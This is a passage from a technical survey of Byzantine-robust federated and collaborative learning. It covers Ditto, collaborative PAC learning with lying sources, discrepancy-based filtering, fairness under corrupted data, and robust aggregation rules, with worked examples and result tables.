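Li and colleagues worked out the best λ for a simple case. There are K devices, and each wants to estimate one number of its own. The honest devices' true numbers are scattered around a common centre with variance τ², which measures heterogeneity (τ is no longer a tilt). Each device has n readings with noise variance σ². For half the squared distance from the device's mean reading, Ditto's answer is

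v = (own mean + λ × shared mean) / (1 + λ).

Without faulty devices, the best tie is λ* = σ²/(nτ²). A device should rely on the others when its own readings are few or noisy, and on itself when the devices differ a lot. Now let K_a of the devices be faulty, with numbers scattered around the same centre with a larger variance τ_a². The best tie becomes

λ* = (σ²/n) · K / [Kτ² + K_a(τ_a² − τ²)/(K − 1)].

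For ten devices with σ²/n = 1 and τ² = 1, λ* is 1 when none are faulty, so a device gives its own mean and the shared mean equal weight. If two devices are faulty with τ_a² = 100, λ* falls to 0.31. When the honest devices are identical (τ² = 0), λ* is infinite without faults and the shared model is best, but two such faulty devices lower λ* to 0.45.

In this setting, the same λ* gives the honest devices both the lowest expected error and the most even performance, so fairness and robustness no longer require different values of λ. But the lowest achievable error still rises with the number and strength of the faulty devices. The analysis also assumes that the faulty devices' errors are scattered around the true centre and partly cancel. The formula doesn't account for Byzantine devices that all push in the same direction, which would shift the shared mean.

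### Results and limits

The next table compares Ditto with the average-loss model and with training alone, again in per cent on honest devices.

| Data | Fault | Shared model | Each device alone | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST | None | 91.1 | 87.6 | 94.3 |
| | 50% mislabelled | 85.5 | 87.6 | 93.7 |
| | 80% mislabelled | 75.3 | 87.9 | 90.7 |
| | 50% model replacement | 27.5 | 87.6 | 87.3 |
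| FEMNIST | None | 80.4 | 62.8 | 83.4 |
| | 50% mislabelled | 72.7 | 62.7 | 76.2 |
| | 80% mislabelled | 57.4 | 60.7 | 67.2 |
| | 15% model replacement | 48.7 | 62.1 | 65.0 |

Ditto does better than the shared model in every row, and under mislabelling it also does clearly better than training each device alone. Across all data sets and attacks, it was about six points more accurate than the strongest filtering rule. On clean data, it beat the tilted loss by about five points on average and reduced variance across devices by about 10%.

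Under severe attacks, the shared model is nearly useless, and Ditto can only fall back on each device's own data. That works on Fashion MNIST, where a device training alone can reach almost 88% accuracy. But Ditto's personal models can't replace a good filter when local data are scarce, as on CelebA, where each device holds one celebrity's photographs and training alone reaches only 69%. When 20% of CelebA devices attempted model replacement, Ditto also reached about 69%, while the median reached 87.0% and clipping 85.3%.

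Combining Ditto with clipping often helped. On FEMNIST with 10% model replacement, accuracy was 79.5% with clipping alone, 69.1% with Ditto alone and 81.3% with both. With 20% replacement, the figures were 6.1%, 65.0% and 67.2%.

The choice of λ is a weakness. Each device picks from three values using its own validation data, but Li and colleagues assume that it also knows whether the attack is strong, meaning model replacement or a majority of faulty devices. If so, it picks from smaller values. Devices with very few validation examples use a fixed λ, 0.1 under strong attacks and 1 otherwise. Knowing the attack's strength can matter a lot. On Fashion MNIST with 50% model replacement, accuracy was 87.3% with λ = 0.1 and 60.6% with λ = 2. On FEMNIST with no attack, the weaker tie of λ = 0.01 lowered accuracy by almost three points compared with λ = 0.1.

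Ditto also does little for an honest owner whose device has bad labels, because the personal model trains on those labels and the device chooses λ by validating on more of them. The experiments exclude such devices from the score. That is the right way to measure harm to others, but it doesn't show how well the personal model works for the owner of a faulty device.

Finally, a device must store its personal model between rounds. A phone that takes part only once can't benefit from the alternating updates. It could fine-tune the finished shared model, but Li and colleagues found that this worked less well under model replacement. A personal model trained alongside the shared one can learn from it before the attack has done most of its damage.

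### Other personal models and a later challenge

Personalisation itself seems to provide much of Ditto's protection. In the same paper, Li and colleagues compared Ditto with other ways of personalising a model when half the devices had mislabelled data, and most of these methods beat the shared model on both FEMNIST and CelebA. On FEMNIST, Ditto reached 76.7% accuracy with the best fixed λ, compared with 75.6% for EWC, which protects the parameters that matter most to the shared model, and 73.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. On CelebA, Ditto reached 72.1%, compared with 75.6% for Per-FedAvg, which trains a shared starting point that adapts quickly to each device.

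In 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported a much worse result for Ditto. They corrupted 30% of the pixels in 30% of the training images and repeated this every round, reasoning that devices keep collecting data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Data | Training images | Federated averaging | Ditto | FedTilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Clean | 95.7 | 99.3 | 98.5 |
| | Corrupted | 95.6 | 99.0 | 98.5 |
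| Fashion MNIST | Clean | 93.7 | 93.8 | 96.4 |
| | Corrupted | 95.8 | 34.8 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Clean | 82.2 | 74.2 | 85.2 |
| | Corrupted | 81.7 | 52.7 | 82.0 |

The MNIST results agree with the original paper, but the others contradict it. On corrupted Fashion MNIST, Ditto was 61 points behind plain averaging. Even on clean CIFAR-10 images, it was eight points behind, and its performance varied more across clients.

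Ditto's objective is probably not to blame. With a strong enough tie, every personal model is almost the same as the shared one, so a well-tuned and fully trained Ditto should at worst come close to averaging. The corruption was also mild, since averaging lost only half a point on CIFAR-10 and did slightly better on corrupted Fashion MNIST than on clean. Zhang and colleagues also report that, in a related test with persistent noise, Ditto's loss was still unstable after 10,000 rounds, while FedTilt's settled within 1,000. This suggests that the training procedure failed, perhaps because the step size was too large for the tie. That is still a practical problem, because a developer has to get the training to work in addition to choosing the objective.

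The tilts also probably don't explain FedTilt's lead on CIFAR-10. Ditto is FedTilt with all the tilts set to zero, and the best local tilts on the corrupted photographs were both −0.1. With a tilt of −0.1, an example whose loss is 5 higher than another's in the same class gets about 60% of the other's weight, which seems too small a change to explain a 29-point difference.

Zhang and colleagues corrupted part of the training images, whereas Li and colleagues made whole devices faulty. FedTilt's local tilts suit the first kind of fault, but its results don't show how it would perform with the mislabelled devices on which the tilted loss performed so badly.

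## Collaborative learning theory: guarantees when some sources lie

Collaborative learning theory gives another reason to use personal models like Ditto's. If even one source may lie, then in some cases no shared model can be accurate for every honest source, however much data they supply. The theory also shows how many extra training examples the personal models need.

### When every source is honest

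Avrim Blum, Nika Haghtalab, Ariel Procaccia and Mingda Qiao proposed collaborative PAC learning in 2017. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that with high probability the classifier's error rate is below a chosen limit, say 10%. Inputs from the n sources may follow different distributions, but a single unknown rule determines the correct label on every source, and some classifier in the class matches that rule exactly. The objective is worst-case because the error must be below the limit on every source.

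Learning a classifier for one source takes a number of examples roughly proportional to d, the VC dimension of the classifier class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The overhead is the total number of examples needed for all n sources divided by the number needed for one. Learning separately for each source has an overhead of n. Blum and colleagues reduced this to order ln n if each source may get its own classifier, and to order (ln n)² if all must share one.

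*Tight Bounds for Collaborative PAC Learning via Multiplicative Weights* (Chen, Zhang and Zhou, 2018) and *Improved Algorithms for Collaborative PAC Learning* (Nguyễn and Zakynthinou, 2018) independently achieved order ln n for a shared classifier also. Every source starts with a weight of 1, and the server repeats three steps.

1. Draw examples from the sources in proportion to their weights, and fit a classifier to them.
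2. Test the classifier on a few new examples from each source.
3. Double the weight of every source on which it did badly.

After about 5 log₂ n rounds, the server combines all the classifiers by majority vote.

The proof compares one source's weight with the total. In Nguyễn and Zakynthinou's version, each round's classifier is so accurate on the weighted mixture that the sources failing the test hold at most an eighth of the weight. Doubling their weights therefore multiplies the total by at most 9/8, so after t rounds the total is at most n(9/8)^t. A source that has failed e times has weight 2^e, which can't exceed the total. With 100 sources and 35 rounds, no source fails more than 12 times. Most of the classifiers are therefore accurate for each source, and so is their majority vote. Each round needs only about as many examples as learning for one source, so the overhead is of order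 ln n.

A source with random labels breaks this argument, because no classifier is accurate on a mixture that includes much of its data. The source fails every test, and its weight doubles each time. If the other 99 sources pass every test, it has 56% of the weight after seven rounds and 91% after ten, much as it would under Group DRO.

Nguyễn and Zakynthinou also cover the case where no perfect classifier exists. They guarantee that the error on every source is at most a little over twice the lowest achievable worst-source error. With two possible labels, every classifier is wrong half the time on a source that labels at random. If one source does this, the lowest achievable worst-source error is at least 50%, so the guarantee allows an error of 100% on every source.

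Later research calls the problem multi-distribution learning. According to a summary in *Learning Distributions from Multiple Data Providers* (2026), papers from 2024 and 2025 found nearly optimal methods that don't assume a perfect classifier exists. *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (2026) reports that a classifier can improve unusually fast as data accumulate when a single source has a limited rate of random label errors, but that this advantage need not carry over to several sources. All these results measure success on every source, so a faulty source still counts in the objective.

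### Two sources that contradict each other

*Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* (Qiao, 2018) allows up to a fraction η of the sources to be Byzantine. Its motivating example is a speech recogniser trained on recordings from many users, some of whom a competitor controls. The server needs to be accurate only for the honest sources, but it isn't told which ones those are.

He shows with a small example that a shared classifier can then be impossible. There are two inputs, one common and one rare, and each source has only one of them. The common input always has label 0, but the server doesn't know the label of the rare one.

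| Source | Its input | Label it reports | When it is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rare | 1 | If the rare input's true label is 1 |
| 2 | Rare | 0 | If the rare input's true label is 0 |
| 3 to n | Common | 0 | Always |

Exactly one of the first two sources is lying. The server receives the same data whichever it is, so it can't do better than guess. If it guesses wrongly, the shared classifier is wrong on every example from an honest source. Collecting more examples doesn't help, because the two sources repeat themselves. Adding honest sources of the common kind doesn't help either, because their data contains nothing about the rare input.

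The server solves the problem by giving each source its own classifier. Source 1's classifier labels the rare input as 1, and source 2's labels it as 0. Whichever source is honest gets a classifier that labels the input correctly, and the lying source gets one that matches its false label.

### The cost of separate answers

For sources that may each get a different classifier, Qiao gives an algorithm with an overhead of order

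ηn + ln n,

provided that n is at most a fixed multiple of d. He also proves that an overhead of order ηn is unavoidable in the worst case. Together with an earlier lower bound of ln n, this makes the algorithm optimal, up to a constant factor, when n and d are of similar size.

| Sources | Share that may lie | ηn | ln n | Sum | Overhead of learning separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 100 |
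| 100 | 1% | 1 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 100 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 4.6 | 14.6 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 9.2 | 1,009.2 | 10,000 |

These calculations leave out constant factors, so they show how the number of examples needed grows, but not how many a real system would need. A network 100 times as large needs about twice as many examples in total if no sources lie, but about 70 times as many if a tenth of them may lie.

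The ln n term comes from rounds of shared learning. In each round, the server looks for a classifier that agrees with all the examples from at least 90% of the remaining sources. It tests this classifier on each remaining source, assigns it to the sources for which it works, and removes them from later rounds. With high probability, each round removes at least half of the remaining sources, so there are at most about log₂ n rounds.

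The ηn term comes from the sources left at the end. Once liars could make up more than a tenth of the remaining sources, the server stops sharing and learns separately for each one. With 100 sources and up to ten liars, this happens after one round, with up to 50 sources left. With at most one liar, sharing continues until fewer than ten sources remain.

The proof that ηn is unavoidable has the lying sources imitate an honest one. Suppose that only one honest source has informative data, and that each of the ηn liars produces the same kind of data, but labelled by a different random rule. With 100 sources and ten liars, the server can't tell which of eleven sources is the honest one, so it must learn a classifier for each of the eleven to be sure of serving it.

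Unlike trimming, this method never discards an honest source because its data is unusual. But each source left at the end must have enough examples to train a model on its own data alone, and a phone with a few hundred examples can't do that for a large model.

### Hard to compute, but not impossible

In the two-source example, even unlimited data and computing power would not produce a reliable shared classifier. Qiao's algorithm is limited by computation instead, because it needs few examples but a very long search. To find a classifier that agrees with 90 of 100 sources, it may have to try all of the roughly 19 trillion groups of 90 or more. If at most one source can lie, it only has to try leaving out each source in turn.

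Qiao conjectures that no fast algorithm can do much better than learning from each source separately once the number of lying sources grows with the total number of sources, n, even as slowly as a small power of n. His evidence uses a graph in which each source is a dot, and two dots are joined if their sources' labels don't conflict. In the cases he constructs, finding a large group of sources that agree means finding a large clique, a set of dots that are all joined to one another. This problem is NP-hard, so his approach almost certainly has no fast version that works in general, but a different approach might still work.

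A similar gap appears with honest sources that follow different rules. Deng and Qiao (2024), in *Collaborative Learning with Different Labeling Functions*, assume that k classifiers are enough to serve all n sources, though the server doesn't know which source needs which. For large d, the overhead is of order k ln(n/k). Finding the k classifiers that best fit the data is NP-hard in general for k of three or more, and for some classes even when k is two. A fast method exists if the sources share the same input distribution and differ only in their labels. This model also covers some faults. If several sources have swapped the same two labels, the model treats the swap as one more rule, so those sources get a classifier with swapped labels and the others get a correct one.

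Christiano (2016), in *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice*, had already found an efficient method for a related problem, which works even when most users are dishonest. Users repeatedly choose among M experts, see how well each expert would have done, and may post the results for others. The method's guarantee compares the performance of any set of honest users with that of the best single expert for that set, and the method doesn't need to know who is in the set. It learns which users each expert should advise, so dishonest reports have little effect on users whose own results disagree. This avoids keeping a separate record for every possible set of users.

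This doesn't disprove Qiao's conjecture, because the method does some computation for every expert in every round. That is practical for a list of experts but not for a class with an enormous number of classifiers.

### Why it helps to know which source an example came from

A shared model becomes possible again if the honest sources all have the same distribution and the server records which source each example came from. An older result shows that without this record, if an adversary controls 10% of the examples in a single data set, no algorithm can guarantee an error below about 11%, however large the data set is. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, prove that the error can approach the best possible if the adversary instead controls fewer than half of the sources and each source supplies enough examples.

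Their method compares sources by discrepancy, the largest difference between any model's average loss on one source and its loss on the other:

disc(i, j) = max over w of |f_i(w) − f_j(w)|.

The server trains only on sources whose discrepancy from at least half the others is small. Honest sources with the same distribution pass this test because their losses converge as their data grow. A faulty source passes only if it is close to at least one honest source. No model's loss then differs much between the two, so including the faulty source does little harm.

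With m examples per source, the excess error is of order

1/√((1 − η)nm) + η/√m,

ignoring logarithms. For ten sources with 1,000 examples each and one faulty source, this is 0.014, compared with 0.032 for an honest source that learns alone. Cooperation therefore pays even with a liar present.

Merging the data first removes this advantage. Konstantinov and colleagues show that if one source in ten is corrupt, it can then cause an error above 1.4% at least one time in twenty, regardless of how much data there is or which algorithm the server applies to the merged set. They also show that extra sources can't make up for having few examples per source. If a fixed share of phones is faulty and each phone has ten examples, the possible error stays above a fixed level even with a million phones.

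*Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) reaches a more cautious conclusion about cooperation. In the decentralised training it analyses, Byzantine participants add an error that doesn't vanish as the amount of data grows. The paper recommends cooperation when honest participants' data differ a lot and each has little of it, but finds cooperation unnecessary when they all have the same distribution.

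The filter assumes one shared distribution, so it excludes exactly the honest sources that a worst-case objective is meant to help. An accurate sensor in a boiler room would fail the comparison, and in the two-source example the server would trust neither source.

A small trusted data set can provide what the comparison lacks. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, measure each source's discrepancy D_i from such a set and choose the mixture weights that minimise

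Σ λ_i D_i + c √(Σ λ_i² / m_i),

where m_i is the number of examples from source i and c sets the balance. The first term favours sources that resemble the trusted data. The second favours using many examples, and is the square root of Mohri and colleagues' skewness in another form. This method works even if most sources are faulty. A few trusted temperature readings from the tenth room would reveal whether its sensor was broken, but trusted readings from the other nine would count against it either way.

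### Filtering 51 sources

*FLEA* (Iofinova, Konstantinov and Lampert, 2021) extends the comparison to sources that differ somewhat. It adds two measures to discrepancy, so that the filter also detects faults that would make a model treat men and women differently. If fewer than half the sources are faulty, the error bound in its theorem includes an extra term proportional to how far the honest sources are from the population the model will serve.

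In one test, the sources were census data from 51 parts of the United States, and the researchers corrupted some of them in eleven ways. The table gives the lowest result across the eleven types of corruption, in per cent. "Parity" is 100 minus the gap, in percentage points, between the rates at which the model gives men and women a positive prediction.

| Method | Accuracy, 10 faulty | Parity, 10 faulty | Accuracy, 25 faulty | Parity, 25 faulty |
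|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fair training | 73.7 | 87.0 | 58.2 | 73.9 |
| DRO | 68.1 | 95.2 | 58.1 | 6.7 |
| Two-level tilt | 74.3 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 39.6 |
| FLEA | 75.4 | 99.5 | 74.0 | 94.2 |
| Clean sources only | 75.2 | 99.6 | 75.1 | 99.6 |

The two-level tilt reduces the weight of high-loss sources and raises the weight of high-loss groups within them. Both this method and DRO sometimes did much worse than ordinary training, although Iofinova and colleagues point out that they were designed for other faults or other definitions of fairness. The 2020 filter hardly changed the results, because it removes a source only when there is enough data to be nearly certain.

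FLEA works without that certainty because it always keeps about half the sources, here the 26 of 51 that best match the rest. An honest but unusual source is therefore likely to be discarded even if no source is faulty. The test doesn't show how much this matters, since it measures accuracy and parity over everyone together.

### Small groups are the easiest to harm

When the adversary can corrupt individual examples anywhere in the data, small groups are the most exposed. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, consider a population of two groups in which the smaller has a share P of the people. An adversary replaces a share ε of the training examples. For some learning problems, every algorithm then has at least an even chance of producing a classifier whose gap in positive predictions between the groups exceeds that of the best classifier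 by

ε / [2P(1 − P)(1 − ε)],

up to a maximum of 1. The same classifier also loses accuracy, but only by ε/(1 − ε) as long as the group isn't extremely small. With 1% of the examples corrupted, the figures are as follows.

| Smaller group's share | Extra error (points) | Extra gap between groups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 5.6 |
| 2% | 1.0 | 25.8 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 51.0 |

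The gap grows because the adversary can concentrate on the smaller group. One per cent of all examples is half the size of a group with a 2% share. The proof, which resembles the two-source example, constructs two populations that need different classifiers. The adversary adds examples that make their training data identical, so neither more data nor more computing power would help.

In another construction, the classifier is as accurate as possible but still has an extra gap of ε/(2P), or 25 points for the 2% group. Checking overall accuracy would not reveal this gap. Konstantinov and Lampert also give algorithms that match these limits up to constant factors. An adversary can thus most easily distort the data of the groups that a worst-case objective is supposed to protect.

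Faults in one group's data can also harm people in another group. Hu, Peale and Shen (2024) illustrate this in *Multigroup Robustness* with two equally large groups, one whose labels are all 0 and one whose labels are all 1. The learner must predict the same label for everyone, so it picks the majority label. If the sample contains 501 ones and 499 zeros, changing two ones to zeros reverses every prediction, including those for the group whose data did not change.

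Their method prevents this by adjusting a trained model until its average prediction is about right for every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. The corruption can then change a group's average prediction only about as much as it changed that group's own data, plus a small allowance. In their experiments on census data, this protection did not reduce accuracy.

However, it doesn't protect a small group from errors in its own data. The guarantee is also weaker for small groups because the allowance applies to the group's average prediction multiplied by its share of the population. An allowance of 0.01 permits a change of 2 points in the average for a group that makes up half the population, but 50 points for a group that makes up 2%.

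## Robust aggregation: the cost of guarding against more faults than there are

Most methods in collaborative learning theory require the server to compare classifiers or losses source by source, but robust aggregation needs only the updates that devices already send. Instead of averaging these updates, the server uses a rule that gives little or no weight to those far from the rest. A worst-case objective does the opposite: minimising the maximum loss gives an accurate sensor in a boiler room half the weight, while robust aggregation usually gives it none.

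The case for filtering is strong because one device can control an average. Suppose that 19 of 20 devices send a change of 1 for some parameter. An attacker who controls the twentieth can make the average −5 by sending −119, and can do the same for every parameter in every round. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018), Yin and colleagues start from this weakness and analyse training with the median and the trimmed mean.

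### Three rules and five updates

Suppose five devices send changes of 2, 3, 4, 7 and 24 for one parameter, and the server expects at most one to be faulty. The average is 8.

- **Coordinate-wise median:** the server takes the middle value, 4.
- **Trimmed mean:** the server drops the highest and lowest values and averages the other three, which gives 4.67. (Unlike most of the trimming in earlier sections, this rule ignores losses.)
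- **Krum:** the server scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its nearest neighbours, then uses only the update with the lowest score. The number of neighbours is n − 2 minus the assumed number of faults, which is 2 here. The neighbours of 3 are 2 and 4, so its score is 1 + 1 = 2. The scores of 2 and 4 are both 5, that of 7 is 25, and that of 24 is 689. The result is 3.

Changing the 24 to 24 million would not affect any of these answers. But if the device that sent 24 is not faulty, the right answer is 8, and the three rules are off by 3.3 to 5.

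The median and the trimmed mean treat each of a model's many parameters separately, so they may drop different devices for different parameters. Krum measures distance over all the parameters together and keeps only one update. Two related rules are the geometric median and centred clipping. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Centred clipping moves any update that lies too far from a reference point closer to it, then averages the updates.

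### Honest devices that differ

Robust aggregation rules can fail even when no device is faulty. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives the example of an odd number of devices, about half of which hold +1 and the rest −1. The average is close to 0, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return +1 or −1, because they are designed to return a typical value and neither value is typical of the whole group.

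The researchers then trained a model to recognise handwritten digits on 20 honest devices. Each digit had a fraction as many examples as the one before it. They also tested a "mimic" attack on balanced data, in which five of 25 devices copied the updates of one honest device. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Mixed" means every device had the same mix of digits, and "split" means different devices had different digits.

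| Rule | Mixed, no faults | Split, no faults | Split, no faults, bucketing | Split, mimic | Split, mimic, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |
| Median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |

According to Karimireddy and colleagues, a score below 90% here means the model has learned only the two or three most common digits and ignored the rest, so the median's 80.4% is worse than it looks. The mimic attack exploits the same weakness by copying one device's updates, which makes that device's data look more typical than they are. A filter has nothing to detect because the copied updates are genuine.

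Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. The server shuffles the devices, averages their updates in small groups (pairs, in this table) and applies the robust rule to the group averages. Averaging blends an unusual update with another one, so it stands out less. But a faulty update spoils its whole group. If four of 20 devices are faulty, up to four of the ten pairs contain one, so the faulty share can double from 20% to 40%. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that some shuffles also leave the groups as different from one another as the devices were. Attackers can do the most damage in those rounds.

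Centred clipping did well without bucketing because it keeps part of every update. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the clipping distance, and the right distance depends on how much honest devices differ from one another.

### A limit on every rule

Better rules can reduce these losses but can't eliminate them, because the server can't tell an attacker's update from that of an honest device with very unusual data.

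The ten sensors show how this becomes a bound. The aim here is the best average fit to the honest devices, so the target is w = 1 if the tenth room is a boiler room and w = 0 if its sensor is broken. Any single answer is therefore off by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases. More generally, suppose that a share δ of the devices differ from the rest by D. The two targets are then δD apart, and in one case the squared error is at least δ²D²/4. If the unusual devices are honest, the variance among honest devices is ζ² = δ(1 − δ)D², so the squared error is at least

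δζ² / [4(1 − δ)].

Karimireddy and colleagues prove a version of this for training in general. For any algorithm, there are cases where the squared gradient at the model it finds is at least of order δζ², where δ is the share of faulty devices and ζ² measures how much the honest devices' gradients differ. Longer training doesn't lower this bound, which is zero only if no devices are faulty or the honest devices' gradients are identical.

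They also prove that training can reach the exact optimum when a single model can fit every honest device perfectly and the faulty share is small enough. The honest gradients shrink to zero as training proceeds, which makes an attacker's updates easier to spot. Karimireddy and colleagues think that large neural networks can usually fit every honest device perfectly. No model can do so if the same input has different correct answers on different devices, as in the boiler room.

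### When the honest devices repeat one another

Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, prove that the condition for exact recovery mentioned earlier is sufficient as well as necessary. The condition is that, with up to t faulty devices, any n − 2t devices are enough to determine the same answer.

Suppose four devices are used to locate a point on a map, and each reports a line that should pass through it. A device's loss at any candidate point is the squared distance from that point to the device's line. Three honest devices report the lines x = 2, y = 3 and x + y = 5, and a faulty one reports x − y = 4. Any two honest lines cross at (2, 3), so two honest devices are enough to determine the answer, as the condition requires for n = 4 and t = 1. The server looks for a point that lies on three of the four lines, and (2, 3) is the only one. With only two honest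 devices and the faulty one, each pair of lines would cross at a different point, and the server could not determine which of the three points was right.

Gupta and Vaidya compare this with error-correcting codes, which can recover a message with a few wrong symbols because the other symbols contain enough information to reconstruct it. The comparison also shows why the condition is so restrictive. It holds only if the honest devices' data are redundant enough that no device has essential information the others lack, so it fails when one of them is a boiler-room sensor whose readings can't be inferred from the rest.

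For devices that don't repeat one another, Gupta and Vaidya offer a weaker guarantee. If losses can't be negative, the server can find the group of n − t devices with the lowest achievable total loss and use that group's best model. The total loss on the honest devices, leaving out at most t of them, is then no higher than the lowest possible total for all the honest devices. With t = 1, this method gives w = 0 for the ten sensors. The guarantee holds even if the tenth sensor is accurate, because it doesn't cover that sensor.

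### Guessing the number of faults

For both trimming and Krum, the server must choose in advance how many faulty devices to allow for. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, analyze what happens when that number is wrong. Let f (here a count, not a loss) be the actual number of faulty devices among n, and f̂ the number the rule is designed to withstand. They measure error as the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest devices' average, relative to the variance of the honest updates.

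If f̂ is below f, the error can be arbitrarily large, as it was when the server trimmed only one of two broken sensors. If f̂ is at least f, then in the worst case the relative error of any such rule is at least

f̂ / (n − f − f̂).

For 20 devices, this gives the following values.

| Faults assumed | No faults | 2 faults | 5 faults | 8 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no limit | no limit | no limit |
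| 2 | 0.11 | 0.125 | no limit | no limit |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.50 | no limit |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 1.14 | 2.00 |

A server that faces two faults and allows for two has a worst-case error of at least 0.125. Allowing for eight raises this to 0.8. Even with no faults, allowing for eight gives 0.67, so the output can be 0.82 standard deviations from the average the server should have used.

A case like the one Chen and colleagues use in their proof about training shows why. Of 20 honest devices, 12 send 0 and 8 send 1. A rule designed to withstand eight faults has to return exactly 0, because the eight that sent 1 might all be faulty and the other 12 agree perfectly. The true average is 0.4, so the squared error is 0.16, all of it from leaving out eight honest devices that differ from the majority. The variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the squared error is about 0.67 times the variance.

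Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, had already proved the result for networks with no faults. The median has no setting for the number of faults, so a server that uses it can't set that number too low. But its worst-case error is always about as large as that of a rule that guards against faults in nearly half the devices. With 20 honest devices, the median's worst-case error is 9/11, or 0.82, compared with 0.11 for a trimmed mean that allows for two faults.

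Chen and colleagues prove that the same fraction, multiplied by the variance of the honest devices' gradients, limits how far training can reduce the error. They also show that replacing each update with the average of its n − f̂ nearest updates and then applying Krum comes within a constant factor of this limit. The constant in their proof is 84, so the fraction is a better guide to how the error grows than to its size.

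### Sixteen devices and a trimmed mean

Chen and colleagues tested this with small colour photographs in ten classes, divided among 16 devices. The faulty devices sent random numbers, and the server used a trimmed mean. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of their three levels of heterogeneity.

| Faults assumed | No faults, very different data | No faults, similar data | 4 faults, very different data | 4 faults, similar data |
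|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6 | 80.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 62.3 | 79.5 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 51.9 | 78.3 | 11.5 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 48.5 | 77.9 | 54.6 | 75.8 |
| 7 | 43.4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 74.0 |

When there are four faults and the devices' data are very different, allowing for only three faults lowers accuracy by 43 points, while allowing for seven lowers it by 11. An operator who doesn't know the number of faults therefore has good reason to guess high. But if there are no faults, allowing for seven lowers accuracy by 22 points when the devices' data are very different and by only about two when they are similar. A trimmed mean that allows for seven faults uses only the two middle values for each parameter.

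The formula predicts these trends but not every comparison. When the server allows for four faults and the data differ greatly across devices, accuracy is higher with four faulty devices (54.6%) than with none (48.5%), although the formula gives a larger error with four. The formula assumes the worst possible attack, while the faulty devices here send random numbers. These tend to be extreme, so the rule probably trims them and keeps more of the honest values.

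Phone networks may have to allow for too many faults even if the operator knows exactly how many phones are faulty. The server usually contacts a small random sample in each round, and some samples contain far more than their share of faults. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, considered 150 devices, 15 of them faulty, over 500 rounds. To be 99% sure that no sample contains more faults than it allows for, the server has to draw at least 26 devices per round and allow for 11 faulty ones. It therefore guards against a faulty share of 42% when the true share is 10%. Chen and colleagues' formula gives about 0.89 for an average sample of this kind, compared with 0.125 if the server used all 150 devices and allowed for 15 faults.

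### Who bears the cost

Allouah and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that filtering may discard minority perspectives, and they describe "a fundamental trade-off between inclusivity and robustness". The survey *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (2024) warns that removing too many clients makes it harder to learn from diverse data and leaves the model with a survival bias.

Few studies have measured who loses from robust aggregation. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (Tory, Ali and colleagues, 2026) examined rare kinds of network attack, using the median as the aggregation rule. With strong privacy noise, the model detected only 52.5% of shellcode attacks and 20% of computer worms, though the worm figure is based on five examples. Every class-by-class result used the median, so these results don't show whether averaging would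 have done better. Detection was much more even across classes without the privacy noise, which suggests that the noise did most of the harm.

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) provides better evidence from three collections of real medical data: heart disease at four hospitals, breast-cancer survival in six regions and skin lesions at six centres. The table shows results when every hospital is honest, the server allows for one fault, and all hospitals count equally. Each cell gives the overall score, followed by the score for the worst-served hospital. For heart disease, the score is accuracy; for breast cancer, the percentage of patient pairs ranked correctly by survival; and for skin lesions, accuracy averaged over classes.

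| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 70.9 / 66.6 | 82.0 / 64.3 | 49.6 / 43.8 |
| Median | 72.8 / 69.8 | 79.2 / 65.6 | 44.3 / 37.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 / 69.8 | 80.5 / 66.3 | 46.5 / 39.5 |
| Krum | – | 69.0 / 51.1 | 23.2 / 17.7 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 / 70.7 | 81.9 / 64.3 | 49.4 / 43.5 |

(Krum needs at least five hospitals to withstand one fault. With four hospitals, a trimmed mean that drops one value from each end is the same as the median.)

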